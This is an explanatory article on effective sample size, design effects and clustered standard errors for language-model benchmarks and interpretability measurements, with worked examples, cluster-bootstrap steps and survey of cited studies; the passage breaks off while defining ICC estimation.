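# Effective sample size and overconfident conclusions in interpretability and AI evaluations

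## What effective sample size is and why correlated data shrink it

Effective sample size is the number of independent observations that would estimate a quantity as precisely as the observations a researcher has. It equals the actual count when the observations are independent, but is smaller, sometimes by a large factor, when they come in groups whose members tend to turn out alike, such as twenty exam questions about one passage. Survey statisticians developed the idea for household samples that interviewers collect village by village. Researchers who study language models also gather much of their data in groups, but often compute error bars as if every data point were independent.

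An evaluation of a language model, or eval, is a set of items, such as questions, prompts or tasks, with a rule for scoring the model's output on each. The result is usually an average, such as the share of questions the model answers correctly or the share of harmful requests it refuses.

Interpretability research instead studies what happens inside the model. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An activation is the vector of numbers the model computes at one layer for one token. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a sentence is true, from activations. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rewrites an activation as a combination of a few learned features. A circuit is a subset of the model's components that researchers think carries out a given behaviour. Measurements of these objects are also often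 averages, such as a probe's accuracy over thousands of tokens, the share of tokens on which an SAE feature is active, or the mean change in output when a researcher disables a circuit.

In both fields the observations tend to come in clusters, which are groups with a common source. Reading-comprehension benchmarks include several questions about each passage, and multilingual benchmarks contain the same question in many languages (Miller, 2024, *Adding Error Bars to Evals*). *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) notes that the prompts in safety benchmarks derive from a modest number of templates and paraphrase families. In interpretability, tokens from one document share a subject and an author.

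### The standard error of a mean

A benchmark score is an estimate. Miller treats the items as a random draw from a much larger, unseen pool of possible items, and the quantity of interest as the model's average score over that whole pool. The standard error is the typical distance between the estimate and the value it would take with unlimited data. For the mean of n independent scores, each with variance σ², it is

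SE = √(σ²/n).

If each answer scores 1 when right and 0 when wrong, and the model is right a fraction p of the time, then σ² = p(1 − p). A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate.

Suppose a benchmark has 50 question templates with 20 variants of each, made by changing the names and numbers, for 1,000 items in all, and a model answers 70% of them correctly. The variance of one score is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21, so the formula gives a standard error of √(0.21/1000) = 0.0145, or 1.45 percentage points, and an interval of ±2.8 points. This standard error is the naive one, which assumes that all 1,000 items are independent.

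Independence enters through the variance of a sum. For any set of scores,

variance of the sum = sum of the variances + sum of the covariances over all ordered pairs of different scores.

Independent scores have zero covariance, so the last term vanishes, and dividing nσ² by n² gives σ²/n. When scores are correlated, the last term remains and can be larger than the variance term, because n scores have n variances but n(n − 1) ordered pairs, each with its own covariance.

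### From the intraclass correlation to the design effect

The intraclass correlation (ICC), written ρ, is the correlation between two observations from the same cluster. Each template has its own underlying difficulty for the model, so the total variance σ² is the sum of the variance between templates and the variance within them. Two variants of one template share only the between-template variance, so ρ is that variance divided by σ². *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) defines the ICC as this ratio.

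If ρ is 0.3 in the example, the between-template variance is 0.3 × 0.21 = 0.063. The model's underlying accuracy therefore varies across templates with a standard deviation of √0.063, or about 25 percentage points, around the mean of 70%. The model nearly always solves some templates and fails others more often than not.

Suppose there are G clusters of m observations each. Gabler, Haeder and Lahiri, in *A model based justification of Kish's formula for design effects*, assume that two scores have covariance ρσ² if they are in the same cluster and zero otherwise. The variance of the mean follows in a few steps, much as in an explanatory note in Kish's *Sampling Errors for Fertility Surveys* (1975).

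1. One cluster contains m scores and m(m − 1) ordered pairs, so the variance of its sum is mσ² + m(m − 1)ρσ², which is mσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].
2. The clusters are independent of one another, so their variances add, and the sum of all Gm scores has variance Gmσ²[1 + (m − 1)ρ].
3. Dividing by (Gm)² turns the sum into a mean, with variance (σ²/Gm) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The factor σ²/Gm is the naive variance. The bracket is the design effect, the true variance of an estimate divided by its variance under independence:

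design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ.

The effective sample size is the nominal number of observations divided by the design effect, here Gm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ].

For the 50 templates, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.3 = 6.7, so the effective sample size is 1000/6.7, or about 149. Summing the variances and covariances directly gives the same design effect. The 1,000 variances add up to 210, and the 50 × 20 × 19 = 19,000 ordered pairs within templates, each with covariance 0.063, add another 1,197. The total of 1,407 is 6.7 times 210. Standard errors grow with the square root of the design effect, which is 2.59 here, so the correct standard error is 3.75 points and the interval widens from ±2.8 to about ±7.4 points.

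The design effect is 1 when ρ = 0, so every item counts as an independent observation. At ρ = 1, all variants of a template succeed or fail together, so the design effect equals m and 1,000 items provide only as much information as 50 independent ones. Even a small correlation can require a large correction, because cluster size multiplies its effect. Kaur calculates that ρ = 0.1 gives a design effect of 1.9 with ten prompts per family and 3.4 with twenty-five.

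Real clusters are seldom equal in size, but the average size is a fair substitute for m when sizes vary little. When they vary a lot, large clusters need more weight, so Kalton, Brick and Lê, in *Estimating components of design effects for use in sample design*, replace m with the sum of the squared cluster sizes divided by the sum of the sizes. In their example of five clusters with 10, 10, 20, 20 and 40 households and ρ = 0.05, using this weighted average of 26 instead of the plain average of 20 raises the design effect from 1.95 to 2.25.

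A researcher has to estimate ρ from the scores, or estimate the clustered standard error directly. The values vary widely. *Who Gets Named* (2026) reports a case close to the example. Four models answered each of 120 prompts five times, the ICC was 0.258, and the 2,400 answers carried as much information as 407 independent ones. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (2026) found almost no inflation in a set of human preference votes where prompts rarely recur. *DiagnosticIQ* (2026), a maintenance benchmark with about 45 questions per underlying rule, has a design effect of about 40.

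Effective sample size describes the variance of an estimate. It is usually not a whole number, and Kaur warns against using it in exact binomial formulas as if it were a count of independent trials.

### Why more variants stop helping

Adding variants to the same templates increases the effective sample size only up to a limit. As m grows, Gm/[1 + (m − 1)ρ] approaches G/ρ. With 50 templates and ρ = 0.3, the limit is about 167, and twenty variants per template already give an effective sample size of about 149.

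The variance of the mean equals the between-template variance divided by G, plus the within-template variance divided by Gm. In the example these terms are 0.063/50 = 0.00126 and 0.147/1000 = 0.000147. More variants per template shrink only the second term, which is already about a tenth of the total. The first term comes from which 50 templates the benchmark happens to contain, so adding variants of those templates doesn't reduce it.

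*How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* inverts the formula for a single cluster to show that an effective size of n₀ requires n₀(1 − ρ)/(1 − n₀ρ) observations, which goes to infinity as n₀ approaches 1/ρ. If each template is a cluster, raising the total effective size from 149 to 160 would take 56 variants per template, or 2,800 items in total. Adding 50 new templates with 20 variants each, or 1,000 more items, would double the effective size to 299.

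Effective sample size has a very low ceiling when a researcher only repeats a measurement on a single item. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) examined language models that graded the same answer many times. For the model with the most correlated grades, going from ten ratings to twenty raised the effective number of ratings from 1.116 to 1.123, and more ratings could not raise it above 1.130.

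### How a 5% test becomes a 45% test

A significance test at the 5% level should reject a true null hypothesis 5% of the time. Suppose the model's accuracy over all possible templates is exactly 70%, and a researcher tests whether it differs from 70% using the naive standard error of 1.45 points. The test rejects whenever the observed score is more than 1.96 × 1.45 = 2.84 points from 70. But scores on benchmarks of this design have a standard deviation of 3.75 points around 70, so the rejection threshold is only 2.84/3.75 = 0.76 true standard deviations away. If the scores are normally distributed, the test rejects the true null hypothesis about 45% of the time.

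In general, the false-positive rate is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds 1.96/√(design effect) in absolute value. The table gives this rate for the same 50 templates with different numbers of variants, keeping accuracy at 70% and ρ at 0.3.

| Variants per template | Items | Effective sample size | Naive 95% interval | Correct 95% interval | True nulls rejected at nominal 5% |
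|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 | ±12.7 | ±12.7 | 5% |
| 5 | 250 | 114 | ±5.7 | ±8.4 | 19% |
| 20 | 1,000 | 149 | ±2.8 | ±7.4 | 45% |
| 100 | 5,000 | 163 | ±1.3 | ±7.0 | 72% |
| 1,000 | 50,000 | 166 | ±0.4 | ±7.0 | 91% |

Collecting more data of the same kind makes the naive analysis worse. The correct interval settles at about ±7 points while the naive one keeps narrowing, so a researcher who relies on the naive interval with 50,000 items will be more confident than one with fewer items, and wrong more often.

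### Where the idea came from

Several disciplines ran into this problem separately. Survey organisations first met it because interviewing households scattered across a country is expensive, so interviewers visit a limited number of areas and question several households in each. The statistician Leslie Kish coined the term "design effect" in 1965 for the resulting change in variance. Kalton and colleagues stress that each estimate in a survey has its own design effect. Within one set of villages, ρ is near zero for age and sex, often 0.03 to 0.05 for other variables, and high for access to a village clinic, because either everyone in a village has access or no one does. By the same reasoning, two models can have different design effects on the same benchmark.

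In psychology, the clusters that researchers neglected were words. To test whether people read nouns faster than verbs, an experimenter might show thirty of each to a group of volunteers. Herbert Clark argued in *The Language-as-Fixed-Effect Fallacy* (1973) that the words are a sample from the language just as the volunteers are a sample of people, and that an analysis which treats the words as fixed supports conclusions about those sixty words only. Forster and Dickinson later simulated such experiments in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy*. In extreme cases, tests that allowed for variation among participants alone, or among words alone, rejected true null hypotheses at least ten times as often as intended. Jeroen Raaijmakers and colleagues objected that the danger depends on the design. As Schuurman (2011) summarizes their position, carefully matching or counterbalancing words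 across conditions greatly reduces the bias, and the simpler test by participants is then enough.

The term "pseudoreplication" comes from ecology and means counting repeated measurements of one unit as independent units. In *Pseudoreplication and the Design of Ecological Field Experiments*, Hurlbert (1984) gives the example of a researcher testing whether maple leaves rot faster at a depth of one metre in a lake than at ten. The researcher puts eight bags of leaves at a single spot at each depth and finds a statistically significant difference. This is good evidence that the two spots differ, but it is no evidence about the effect of depth, because two spots at the same depth might have differed just as much. The mistake is generalizing from two spots to two depths, and it can happen even when the measurements and arithmetic are correct. Hurlbert examined 176 experimental studies and found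 pseudoreplication in 27% of them, or 48% of those that used inferential statistics.

Economists met the problem in regressions that explain individual outcomes with group-level variables. Moulton (1990), in *An Illustration of a Pitfall in Estimating the Effects of Aggregate Variables*, related the earnings of 18,946 workers to characteristics of the 49 states in which they lived. The part of earnings that the regression left unexplained had a correlation of only 0.032 between workers in the same state. But the average state contributed 387 workers, and Cameron and Miller (2015) calculate in *A Practitioner’s Guide to Cluster-Robust Inference* that the estimated variance was therefore too small by a factor of 1 + 0.032 × 386, or about 13.3, and the standard errors by a factor of 3.7. Moulton also added a random number for each state and state variables with no plausible bearing on wages,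 such as newspaper circulation. Some of these, including the random number, came out statistically significant, as Cheah (2009) recounts in *Clustering Standard Errors or Modeling Multilevel Data?*. Cheah also points out that Moulton's correction is the same as the survey statisticians' design effect.

In a regression where the explanatory variable varies within clusters, Cameron and Miller give the inflation as approximately 1 + (m − 1)ρₓρ, where ρₓ is the within-cluster correlation of that variable. State characteristics are identical for everyone in a state, so ρₓ is 1 and the inflation is at its greatest. If ρₓ is zero, there is no inflation. In the template benchmark, the full design effect would apply to a comparison between algebra templates and geometry templates, but it might not apply to a comparison between two wordings that occur equally often in every template.

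## Deciding what counts as one observation

The design effect of 6.7 in the template example depends on which templates the researcher wants the score to describe, and no formula can determine that choice. Differences between templates add uncertainty only if the score is meant to describe templates outside the benchmark as well as the 50 inside it. Two researchers with the same 1,000 scores can therefore correctly report different standard errors if they are describing different populations.

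### A fixed list or a sample

A benchmark can be treated as a fixed list of items. Anyone who repeats the evaluation uses the same items, so the score has no sampling error over items. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026), a study of how to shorten benchmarks, takes this approach. It treats each model's score on each of the N items as fixed, so error arises only when a researcher runs a random subset of k items. The standard error is then the standard deviation of the item scores multiplied by √[(N − k)/(k(N − 1))], which is zero when k = N. Any remaining uncertainty comes from the model, which may answer the same question differently if asked again.

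On the other view, the items are a sample from a larger, imagined population, as Miller assumes. In *New Report*, a February 2026 summary of its publication AI 800-3, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the questions in the benchmark, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. Confidence intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they account for the selection of the questions. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

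Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, measured the gap between the two readings. They ran 16 models five times each on 99 programming problems. Let σ_b² be the variance between problems in a model's chance of success, and μ_w the average variance between runs on the same problem. With N problems and R runs per problem, the variance of the score is

- (σ_b² + μ_w/R)/N if the score describes a population of problems, and
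- μ_w/(NR) if it describes these N problems only.

An analyst who treats all 495 runs as independent estimates the variance of the mean as (σ_b² + μ_w)/(NR), which is wrong both for new problems and for the fixed list. The median ICC between runs on one problem was 0.744. By the design-effect formula, the pooled interval should be too narrow for new problems by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.744), or 1.99. For the fixed list, it should be too wide by a factor of 1/√(1 − 0.744), or 1.98. The measured median factors were 2.05 and 1.96, respectively.

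Ye (2026), in *Variance-adaptive confidence regions for fixed-benchmark binomial mixtures, with application to LLM evaluation*, gives the limiting case of a model that always solves half the problems and never solves the other half. Every repetition yields exactly 50%, so the score describes performance on that list without error, but it may not predict performance on other problems well. Ye considers the fixed list the right target for reporting performance on a published benchmark, comparing two models on the same problems, or auditing a bank of test items. The population is the right target when the problems stand in for a wider class of tasks. This usually applies to questions such as whether reinforcement learning narrows the range of problems a model can solve, and to most claims that one model "is better at mathematics" than another.

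Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024) challenge the idea of an imagined population in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*. They argue that the prompts in a benchmark are generally not a random sample from any real distribution, and that the distribution of interest differs between applications. For example, two companies that both need a model to judge whether one sentence follows from another may send it very different sentences. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their own data were not randomly sampled. They took the most recent public problems on a website, which amounts to a census of one period, and they call it an idealisation to treat those problems as a sample from a larger population.

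These objections restrict what the standard error covers, but they don't make the fixed-list standard error suitable for general claims. If a benchmark uses 50 templates and could as easily have used 50 others, the standard error over templates describes how much the score depends on which 50 it uses. It doesn't cover the possibility that real users ask quite different questions. A claim about real use carries both the sampling uncertainty and an unknown bias from the choice of material.

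### Why correlation alone does not decide

Textbooks usually tell researchers to cluster standard errors when outcomes within a group are correlated. Abadie, Athey and colleagues (2017), in *When Should You Adjust Standard Errors for Clustering?*, object that this reason would justify clustering in too many cases. Wages are correlated among workers of the same age, just as they are among workers in the same state, yet economists commonly cluster by state and not by age.

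They argue instead that a study's design determines whether to cluster standard errors, and they name two designs that call for it. In clustered sampling, researchers draw some groups from a larger set and then draw units within them. In clustered assignment, units in the same group tend to receive the same treatment. If a study uses neither design, they advise against clustering, even if it would change the standard error.

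In their simulation, clustering the standard errors when it wasn't needed made the intervals far too wide. The population had 10 million units in 100 equal clusters. The treatment raised outcomes by 1 in half of the clusters and lowered them by 1 in the other half, so its average effect was zero. Each unit was randomly assigned to treatment independently of the others, and each simulated study sampled about 1% of the units at random, which included units from all 100 clusters. The ordinary standard error was 0.007, and its 95% intervals contained the true effect 95.0% of the time. The clustered standard error was 0.051, and its intervals practically always contained the true effect. If the population had instead had 1,000 clusters and the study had sampled 100 of them, the clustered standard error would have been correct and the ordinary one wrong. The sample would look the same in both cases,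 so researchers can't tell from the data which standard error is correct.

Between these extremes, Abadie and colleagues show that the variance due to clustered sampling is multiplied by 1 − P, where P is the share of the population's clusters that the sample includes. The same logic applies to the mean score in the template example, where the between-template term is 0.00126 and the within-template term is 0.000147.

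| Templates the score should describe | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Only the 50 in the benchmark, with new variants | 1.21 | ±2.4 |
| A set of 100, of which the benchmark contains a random half | 2.79 | ±5.5 |
| An unlimited supply of similar templates | 3.75 | ±7.4 |

For the fixed 50, even the naive standard error of 1.45 points is slightly too large.

A reading-comprehension benchmark usually belongs in the bottom row. It uses a few hundred passages from a vast stock of text, another edition would use different ones, and nobody cares about these passages in particular, so the passage is a cluster. Subjects are often strata instead, which are groups that every possible sample includes. GPQA-Diamond, a benchmark of difficult science questions, covers biology, chemistry and physics. NIST found its chemistry questions particularly hard for the 22 models it tested,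 so scores within a subject are correlated. But if the claim concerns those three sciences, another edition would cover the same three, and differences between them add no uncertainty to the overall score. A researcher who wanted to generalize to science as a whole would have a sample of three subjects, which is too few for any standard error to be of much use.

When an experiment compares conditions, what counts as one observation depends partly on how the conditions were assigned. Suppose a researcher tests two prompt wordings. If every variant of a template gets the same wording, the template is the unit that received the treatment, and the analysis has to cluster by template. If the wording is randomized separately for each item, the assignment gives no reason to cluster, but the way the templates were sampled still may. If they were sampled from a larger pool and the better wording differs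 between templates, another set of templates would give a different average effect.

### The usual groupings

The table lists groupings that recur in language model evaluations. The last column applies when the claim extends beyond the benchmark's sources.

| Observations | What they share | Cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Questions on one passage | The text the model must understand | Passage |
| Translations of one question | Content and reasoning | Original question |
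| Paraphrases of one prompt | Meaning and usually the right answer | Original prompt |
| Fills of one template | Structure and method of solution | Template |
| Near-duplicates | Almost all their wording | Set of duplicates |
| Tasks from one code repository | Codebase, conventions and tests | Repository |
| Repeated answers to one prompt | Everything except the model's random choices | Prompt |

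The mathematics benchmark MGSM has 2,500 items but only 250 distinct questions, each in ten languages. Repeated answers to the same question are the easiest grouping to handle. Miller advises averaging the answers to each question and computing the standard error from those averages. Repeated answers are usually strongly dependent. In Zhou and colleagues' data, models passed all five runs or failed all five on an average of 79.7% of problems.

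The observations can also be models. Studies of how ability grows with model size often treat each entry on a public leaderboard as a separate data point. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 entries on the Open LLM Leaderboard. They point out that many are modified versions of a few base models, and call this pseudoreplication.

*KinyaMed* (Bayizere, 2026) is the most extreme case of template filling. Bayizere set out to build a classifier that sorts patients' messages in Kinyarwanda, a language of Rwanda, by urgency. A generator wrapped each hand-written sentence in different greetings, time expressions, contexts and closing lines. One sentence about a fever with a rash yielded 446 rows, all labeled "urgent". The evaluation set had 17,942 rows built from nine sentences. If the rows were independent, an accuracy of 70% would have an interval of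 ±0.7 points.

Bayizere explains that the useful estimate is how the result would change with nine other sentences, which comes from resampling sentences. Resampling rows only estimates how it would change with more rewrappings of the same nine. His acceptance test counts sentences, and it produced no metrics for this set.

Even nine is a high estimate, because one sentence accounts for 50.02% of the rows. If all rows from a sentence succeeded or failed together, the formula for unequal clusters would put the effective sample size at no more than about 3.6. With an ICC of 0.5, the limit would be about 7. Bayizere didn't estimate the ICC, and the rows are not perfectly interchangeable, since capitalising the text changed the model's prediction for 31.5% of 200 sampled inputs. He also notes that rows carry more information than his sentence count implies if the generator varies a sentence's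 syntax or content and not just its wrapping, or if the task depends on surface form, as in identifying a text's author.

### Nested and crossed groupings

Groupings are nested when each smaller group lies inside exactly one larger group. *JudgeSense* (2026) is a benchmark that tests how much language models used as graders depend on the wording of their instructions. Its repeated measurements are nested within items, and the items are nested within shared sources. The 250 relevance items come from 50 search topics, and the 250 coherence items come from 92 documents.

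When groupings are nested, the rule is to cluster at the highest sampled level. A clustered standard error allows for any correlation within clusters, so clustering by topic accounts for correlation between items on the same topic and between repeated measurements of an item. Clustering by item would miss the correlation between items. When *JudgeSense* recomputed its intervals by resampling sources instead of items, none of its conclusions changed.

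Abadie and colleagues argue that clustering above the highest sampled level can make standard errors needlessly large, even in big samples. They are responding to the consensus among economists, which they quote from Cameron and Miller, to use larger clusters when possible until there are too few of them. The disagreement matters most when the design is unclear. If nobody knows whether the topics are a sample or a complete list, the larger cluster is the cautious choice for a general claim, but the width of the interval then reflects that caution as well as the data.

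Two groupings are crossed when every member of one appears with every member of the other. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave eleven models the same scenarios about cultural values in English and in Russian, so scenario and language are crossed. They treat the scenario as the unit of analysis. That suits a claim about these two languages, because they chose those languages rather than sampling them. A claim about languages in general would also have to allow for the choice of languages, and two are too few to serve as a sample.

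A crossed factor is easy to miss when it has only one level, such as a single prompt wording used for a whole benchmark. That wording shifts all the scores together. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) shows in simulations that naive intervals miss the true value more often as items are added, because variance from the choice of prompt or grader doesn't shrink with the number of items. Suppose accuracy varies across reasonable wordings with a standard deviation of 2 points. With 10,000 independent items and 70% accuracy, the standard error over items is 0.46 points, but the standard error for performance under a randomly chosen wording is 2.05 points. Clustering the items can't reveal the difference because they all share one wording. The researcher has to try several wordings or restrict the claim to the one used.

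### Finding groups that nobody labelled

Many benchmarks come without passage or template labels. The best evidence about hidden groups is the record of where each item came from, though that record can be misread. An earlier version of the *JudgeSense* analysis inferred the groups from the items' names and wrongly reported its factuality and preference items as ungrouped. The 250 factuality items came from 125 source records, each of which supplied one accurate and one inaccurate statement, and the 130 preference items came from 68 questions.

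Text similarity helps when no record exists. The usual method converts each item into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and looks for embeddings that are close together. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) applied the Hopkins statistic, which is near 0.5 for randomly scattered points and approaches 1 for strongly clustered ones. Every benchmark or category it tested scored above 0.6, and the standard part of HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, scored 0.632. These results show that the texts are clustered, but the design effect depends on whether the scores are clustered. For example, two questions about the French Revolution may have similar embeddings even though a model's scores on them are only weakly correlated.

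Similarity measures also miss real groups. KinyaMed contains a first-person and a third-person version of the sentence about fever and rash. Their word overlap is 0.40, below the 0.85 threshold of the project's near-duplicate filter, and their stored forms share no opening characters. Bayizere could group them only because the authoring record lists them under one medical concept.

Another clue is that models succeed and fail on the same items. *Rethinking LLM Evaluation* (2025) measures the redundancy of two items by comparing their texts and by comparing the model rankings they produce. Ailem and colleagues had earlier tested for shared patterns of success on four benchmarks, with 8 to 14 models and 1,005 to 1,221 prompts per benchmark. For each pair of prompts, they measured how similar the models' scores were. They then shuffled each model's scores across prompts, which preserves the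 model's average but breaks any link between prompts, and compared the similarities before and after shuffling.

On the three benchmarks with right-or-wrong answers, the full distribution of similarities differed from the shuffled one (p = 0.00002). Tests on the average similarity gave mixed results, with p-values from 0.0009 to 0.60. When the researchers sorted prompts into clusters, the silhouette score, which measures how well separated clusters are, was 0.52 to 0.61 on these benchmarks, compared with 0.21 to 0.29 after shuffling. On the fourth benchmark, which tests news summarization, the score was 0.25 before shuffling and 0.21 after. Similar wording explained the shared patterns only for news summaries. On ANLI, a benchmark of logical relations between sentences, the patterns were unrelated to how similar the prompts were, but were related to how similar human annotators' explanations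 of a model's failures were. Prompts that looked unrelated could share a failure point such as arithmetic.

These results are weaker evidence of clustering than they seem. Shuffling each model's scores makes all prompts equally difficult on average. If some prompts are easy for every model and others hard, the real data will differ from the shuffled data even when the authors wrote every prompt independently. Independent prompts can vary in difficulty, and the naive standard error already accounts for that.

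Later work accounts for model ability and item difficulty before looking for dependence. To calculate Yen's Q3 statistic, researchers predict each model's score on each item from the model's ability and the item's properties, then correlate the prediction errors of two items across models. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) found average Q3 values of 0.004 on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, and 0.002 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. After an adjustment, only 1.0% and 0.2% of item pairs, respectively, exceeded 0.20, and the paper concludes that independence holds reasonably well. But when Hardy and colleagues fitted six statistical structures to scores from six other benchmarks, some pairs of items stayed correlated under all of them. Flexible structures still fitted well when the researchers randomly reassigned items to benchmarks, so benchmark labels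 explain only part of the dependence.

A small share of correlated pairs doesn't guarantee a small design effect. In the template example, only 1.9% of item pairs share a template, yet the design effect is 6.7. Q3 also removes item difficulty, including any difficulty that variants of a template share, and this shared difficulty causes much of the uncertainty in a single model's score. Low Q3 values are therefore more reassuring for comparisons between models than for the error bar on one score.

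### Why clusters must not come from the scores

An analyst who forms clusters from correlated successes and failures in the scores under analysis can produce almost any standard error. Suppose a model answers 700 of 1,000 independent items correctly, so the naive standard error is 1.45 points. If the analyst sorts the items into 100 groups of ten, each with exactly seven correct answers, every group has the same average and the clustered standard error is zero. If the analyst instead puts all the correct answers in one group and all the wrong ones in another, the clustered standard error is 29.7 points. Neither figure describes how the score would vary with new items.

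Automatically clustering items by their score patterns produces a milder form of the second error, because it groups items with similar outcomes and so creates some of the correlation that the standard error then measures. Using scores from other models does not fully solve the problem, since a question that was hard for them will probably be hard for the new model too. Ailem and colleagues built clusters from scores, but used them to reweight the benchmarks, not to compute standard errors. Some models moved by as many as five places under the new weights, which is evidence that rankings depend on the mix of prompts but doesn't measure sampling error.

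Researchers can still use shared errors to choose which items to inspect. If those items turn out to share a template or source document, that source defines the cluster, which has to include every item from it, whether or not the scores agree. Trying several groupings and keeping the one with the most convenient interval is wrong for the same reason, so it is safest to fix the grouping before running the models.

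## Computing a clustered standard error for one score

Once a researcher has fixed the grouping, a clustered standard error requires only a score and a cluster label for each item. Current practice in language model evaluation comes from Miller, who adapted a formula that social scientists use for clustered data. Let s_ic be the score on item i in cluster c, and s̄ the mean of all n scores. Then

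SE_clustered = √[SE_naive² + (1/n²) Σ_c Σ_i Σ_{j≠i} (s_ic − s̄)(s_jc − s̄)].

The term SE_naive² is the naive variance of the mean, estimated as the sum of the squared deviations from s̄ divided by n(n − 1). The triple sum multiplies the deviations of every ordered pair of different items in the same cluster and adds up the products. A product is positive when the model did better than average on both items or worse on both, and negative when it did better on one and worse on the other. The triple sum therefore estimates the covariances that the naive formula sets to zero. It leaves out pairs from different clusters because the clustered formula assumes that clusters are independent. Clusters can differ in size and in how strongly their items are correlated.

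Miller derives the formula by treating the mean as a regression with an intercept and no explanatory variables. The derivation also gives a shortcut, because the squares and cross-products of a cluster add up to the square of its total deviation:

1. If the model answered an item several times, average those answers so that each item has one score.
2. Subtract the overall mean from every item's score.
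3. Add up the deviations within each cluster and square each total.
4. Add the squared totals, divide by n², and take the square root.

The shortcut divides the squared deviations by n², while the formula above divides them by n(n − 1). The difference hardly matters with more than a hundred items.

### A worked example

Suppose a benchmark has four passages with three questions each, and a model answers three questions correctly on the first passage, two on the second, one on the third and none on the fourth. The mean score is 0.5, so each correct answer deviates from the mean by +0.5 and each wrong answer by −0.5.

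| Passage | Scores | Sum of squared deviations | Sum of cross-products | Squared total deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 0.75 | +1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 0 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| C | 1, 0, 0 | 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 0.75 | +1.5 | 2.25 |
| All | | 3.0 | +2.0 | 5.0 |

The naive formula uses only the squared deviations and gives a standard error of √[3/(12 × 11)] = 0.151. The cross-products add 2/144 = 0.0139 to the naive variance of 0.0227, which raises the standard error to √0.0366 = 0.191. The shortcut gives √(5/144) = 0.186.

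The increase comes from passages A and D, where the model got all the questions right or all of them wrong. In B and C, more pairs of answers disagree than agree, so their cross-products are negative. If every passage were like B or C, the clustered standard error would be smaller than the naive one. This can happen on a real benchmark that includes a true and a false version of each statement, if the model tends to answer "true" to both.

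When clusters are equal in size, the clustered standard error is almost the same as the ordinary standard error of the cluster averages, which here are 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. It therefore depends on the number of clusters, and four is far too few for a real analysis.

### How researchers use and extend the formula

*EU-Agent-Bench* (2025), which tests whether AI agents act illegally under EU law, is a typical application. The paper expanded 60 original user requests into 600, ran each one ten times, and averaged the ten trials. It then applied Miller's formula to the 600 averages, clustering them by original request. It reports naive intervals beside the clustered ones, so readers can see how much the correction matters. Miller also recommends stating the number of clusters next to the number of questions.

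Later work deals with cases the formula doesn't cover. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) proposes a Bayesian model for benchmarks too small for the formula. It gives each cluster its own accuracy, drawn from a distribution around the language model's overall accuracy, and estimates the spread of that distribution from the data. *Handling Missing Responses under Cluster Dependence with Applications to Language Model Evaluation* (2025) considers evaluations with missing responses. Dropping those items can bias the score if, say, responses go missing more often on hard passages. The paper's estimator combines a model of which responses are missing with a model of the scores, and both can depend on the cluster's characteristics.

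### The cluster bootstrap

A bootstrap estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data and recomputing the result. The cluster bootstrap resamples whole clusters:

1. Draw G clusters at random, with replacement, from the G clusters in the benchmark. Some will appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Keep every item of each drawn cluster, and include the items twice if the cluster came up twice.
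3. Compute the score on the resulting set of items.
4. Repeat these steps a few thousand times.
5. Take the standard deviation of the recomputed scores as the standard error, and their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as a 95% interval.

With enough resamples of the four passages, the standard error settles at 0.186, the same value the shortcut gives. Resampling the twelve questions individually would give 0.144, because it breaks up the clusters and treats the questions as independent, as the naive formula does.

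The bootstrap has no benefit for a plain average and takes more computing time. Miller considers it unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the estimator is complicated. It is preferable for results whose standard error has no simple formula, such as a median, a model's rank on a leaderboard, or an F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. Its percentile interval can be asymmetric and can't extend below 0% or above 100%. However, Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow when the sample is small.

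When a model has answered each question several times, the analyst could also resample the answers within each drawn question. Zhou and colleagues point out that this counts some of the noise twice, because a question's observed average already contains the randomness of its answers. In their simulations of 99 problems with five runs each, the extra step widened the intervals by 0.3% to 4.8%. The nominal 95% intervals contained the true value in 94.9% to 95.6% of simulated datasets with the extra step and 93.5% to 94.8% without it, so either version is acceptable. Intervals computed by pooling all the runs contained the true value in only 60% to 72% of datasets.

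*bootstrap confidence intervals for llm evaluation* (2026), a post on the engineering blog of the job-search company Indeed, describes another variant, which picks one of the stored answers at random each time it draws an input. Indeed suggests it for products that will call the model only once per input. The interval shows how much a score from single answers would vary, so it is wider than the interval for the average of all the answers.

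### Estimating the ICC and the effective sample size

The clustered standard error doesn't require an estimate of the ICC. But the ICC is useful for planning a new benchmark with a different cluster size, and for comparing how strongly items are correlated in different benchmarks. The usual estimator comes from a one-way analysis of variance, which splits the variation in scores into two mean squares:

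- MSB = m Σ_c (s̄_c − s̄)²/(G − 1), the variation between clusters
- MSW = Σ_c Σ_i (s_ic − s̄_c)²/(n − G), the variation within clusters

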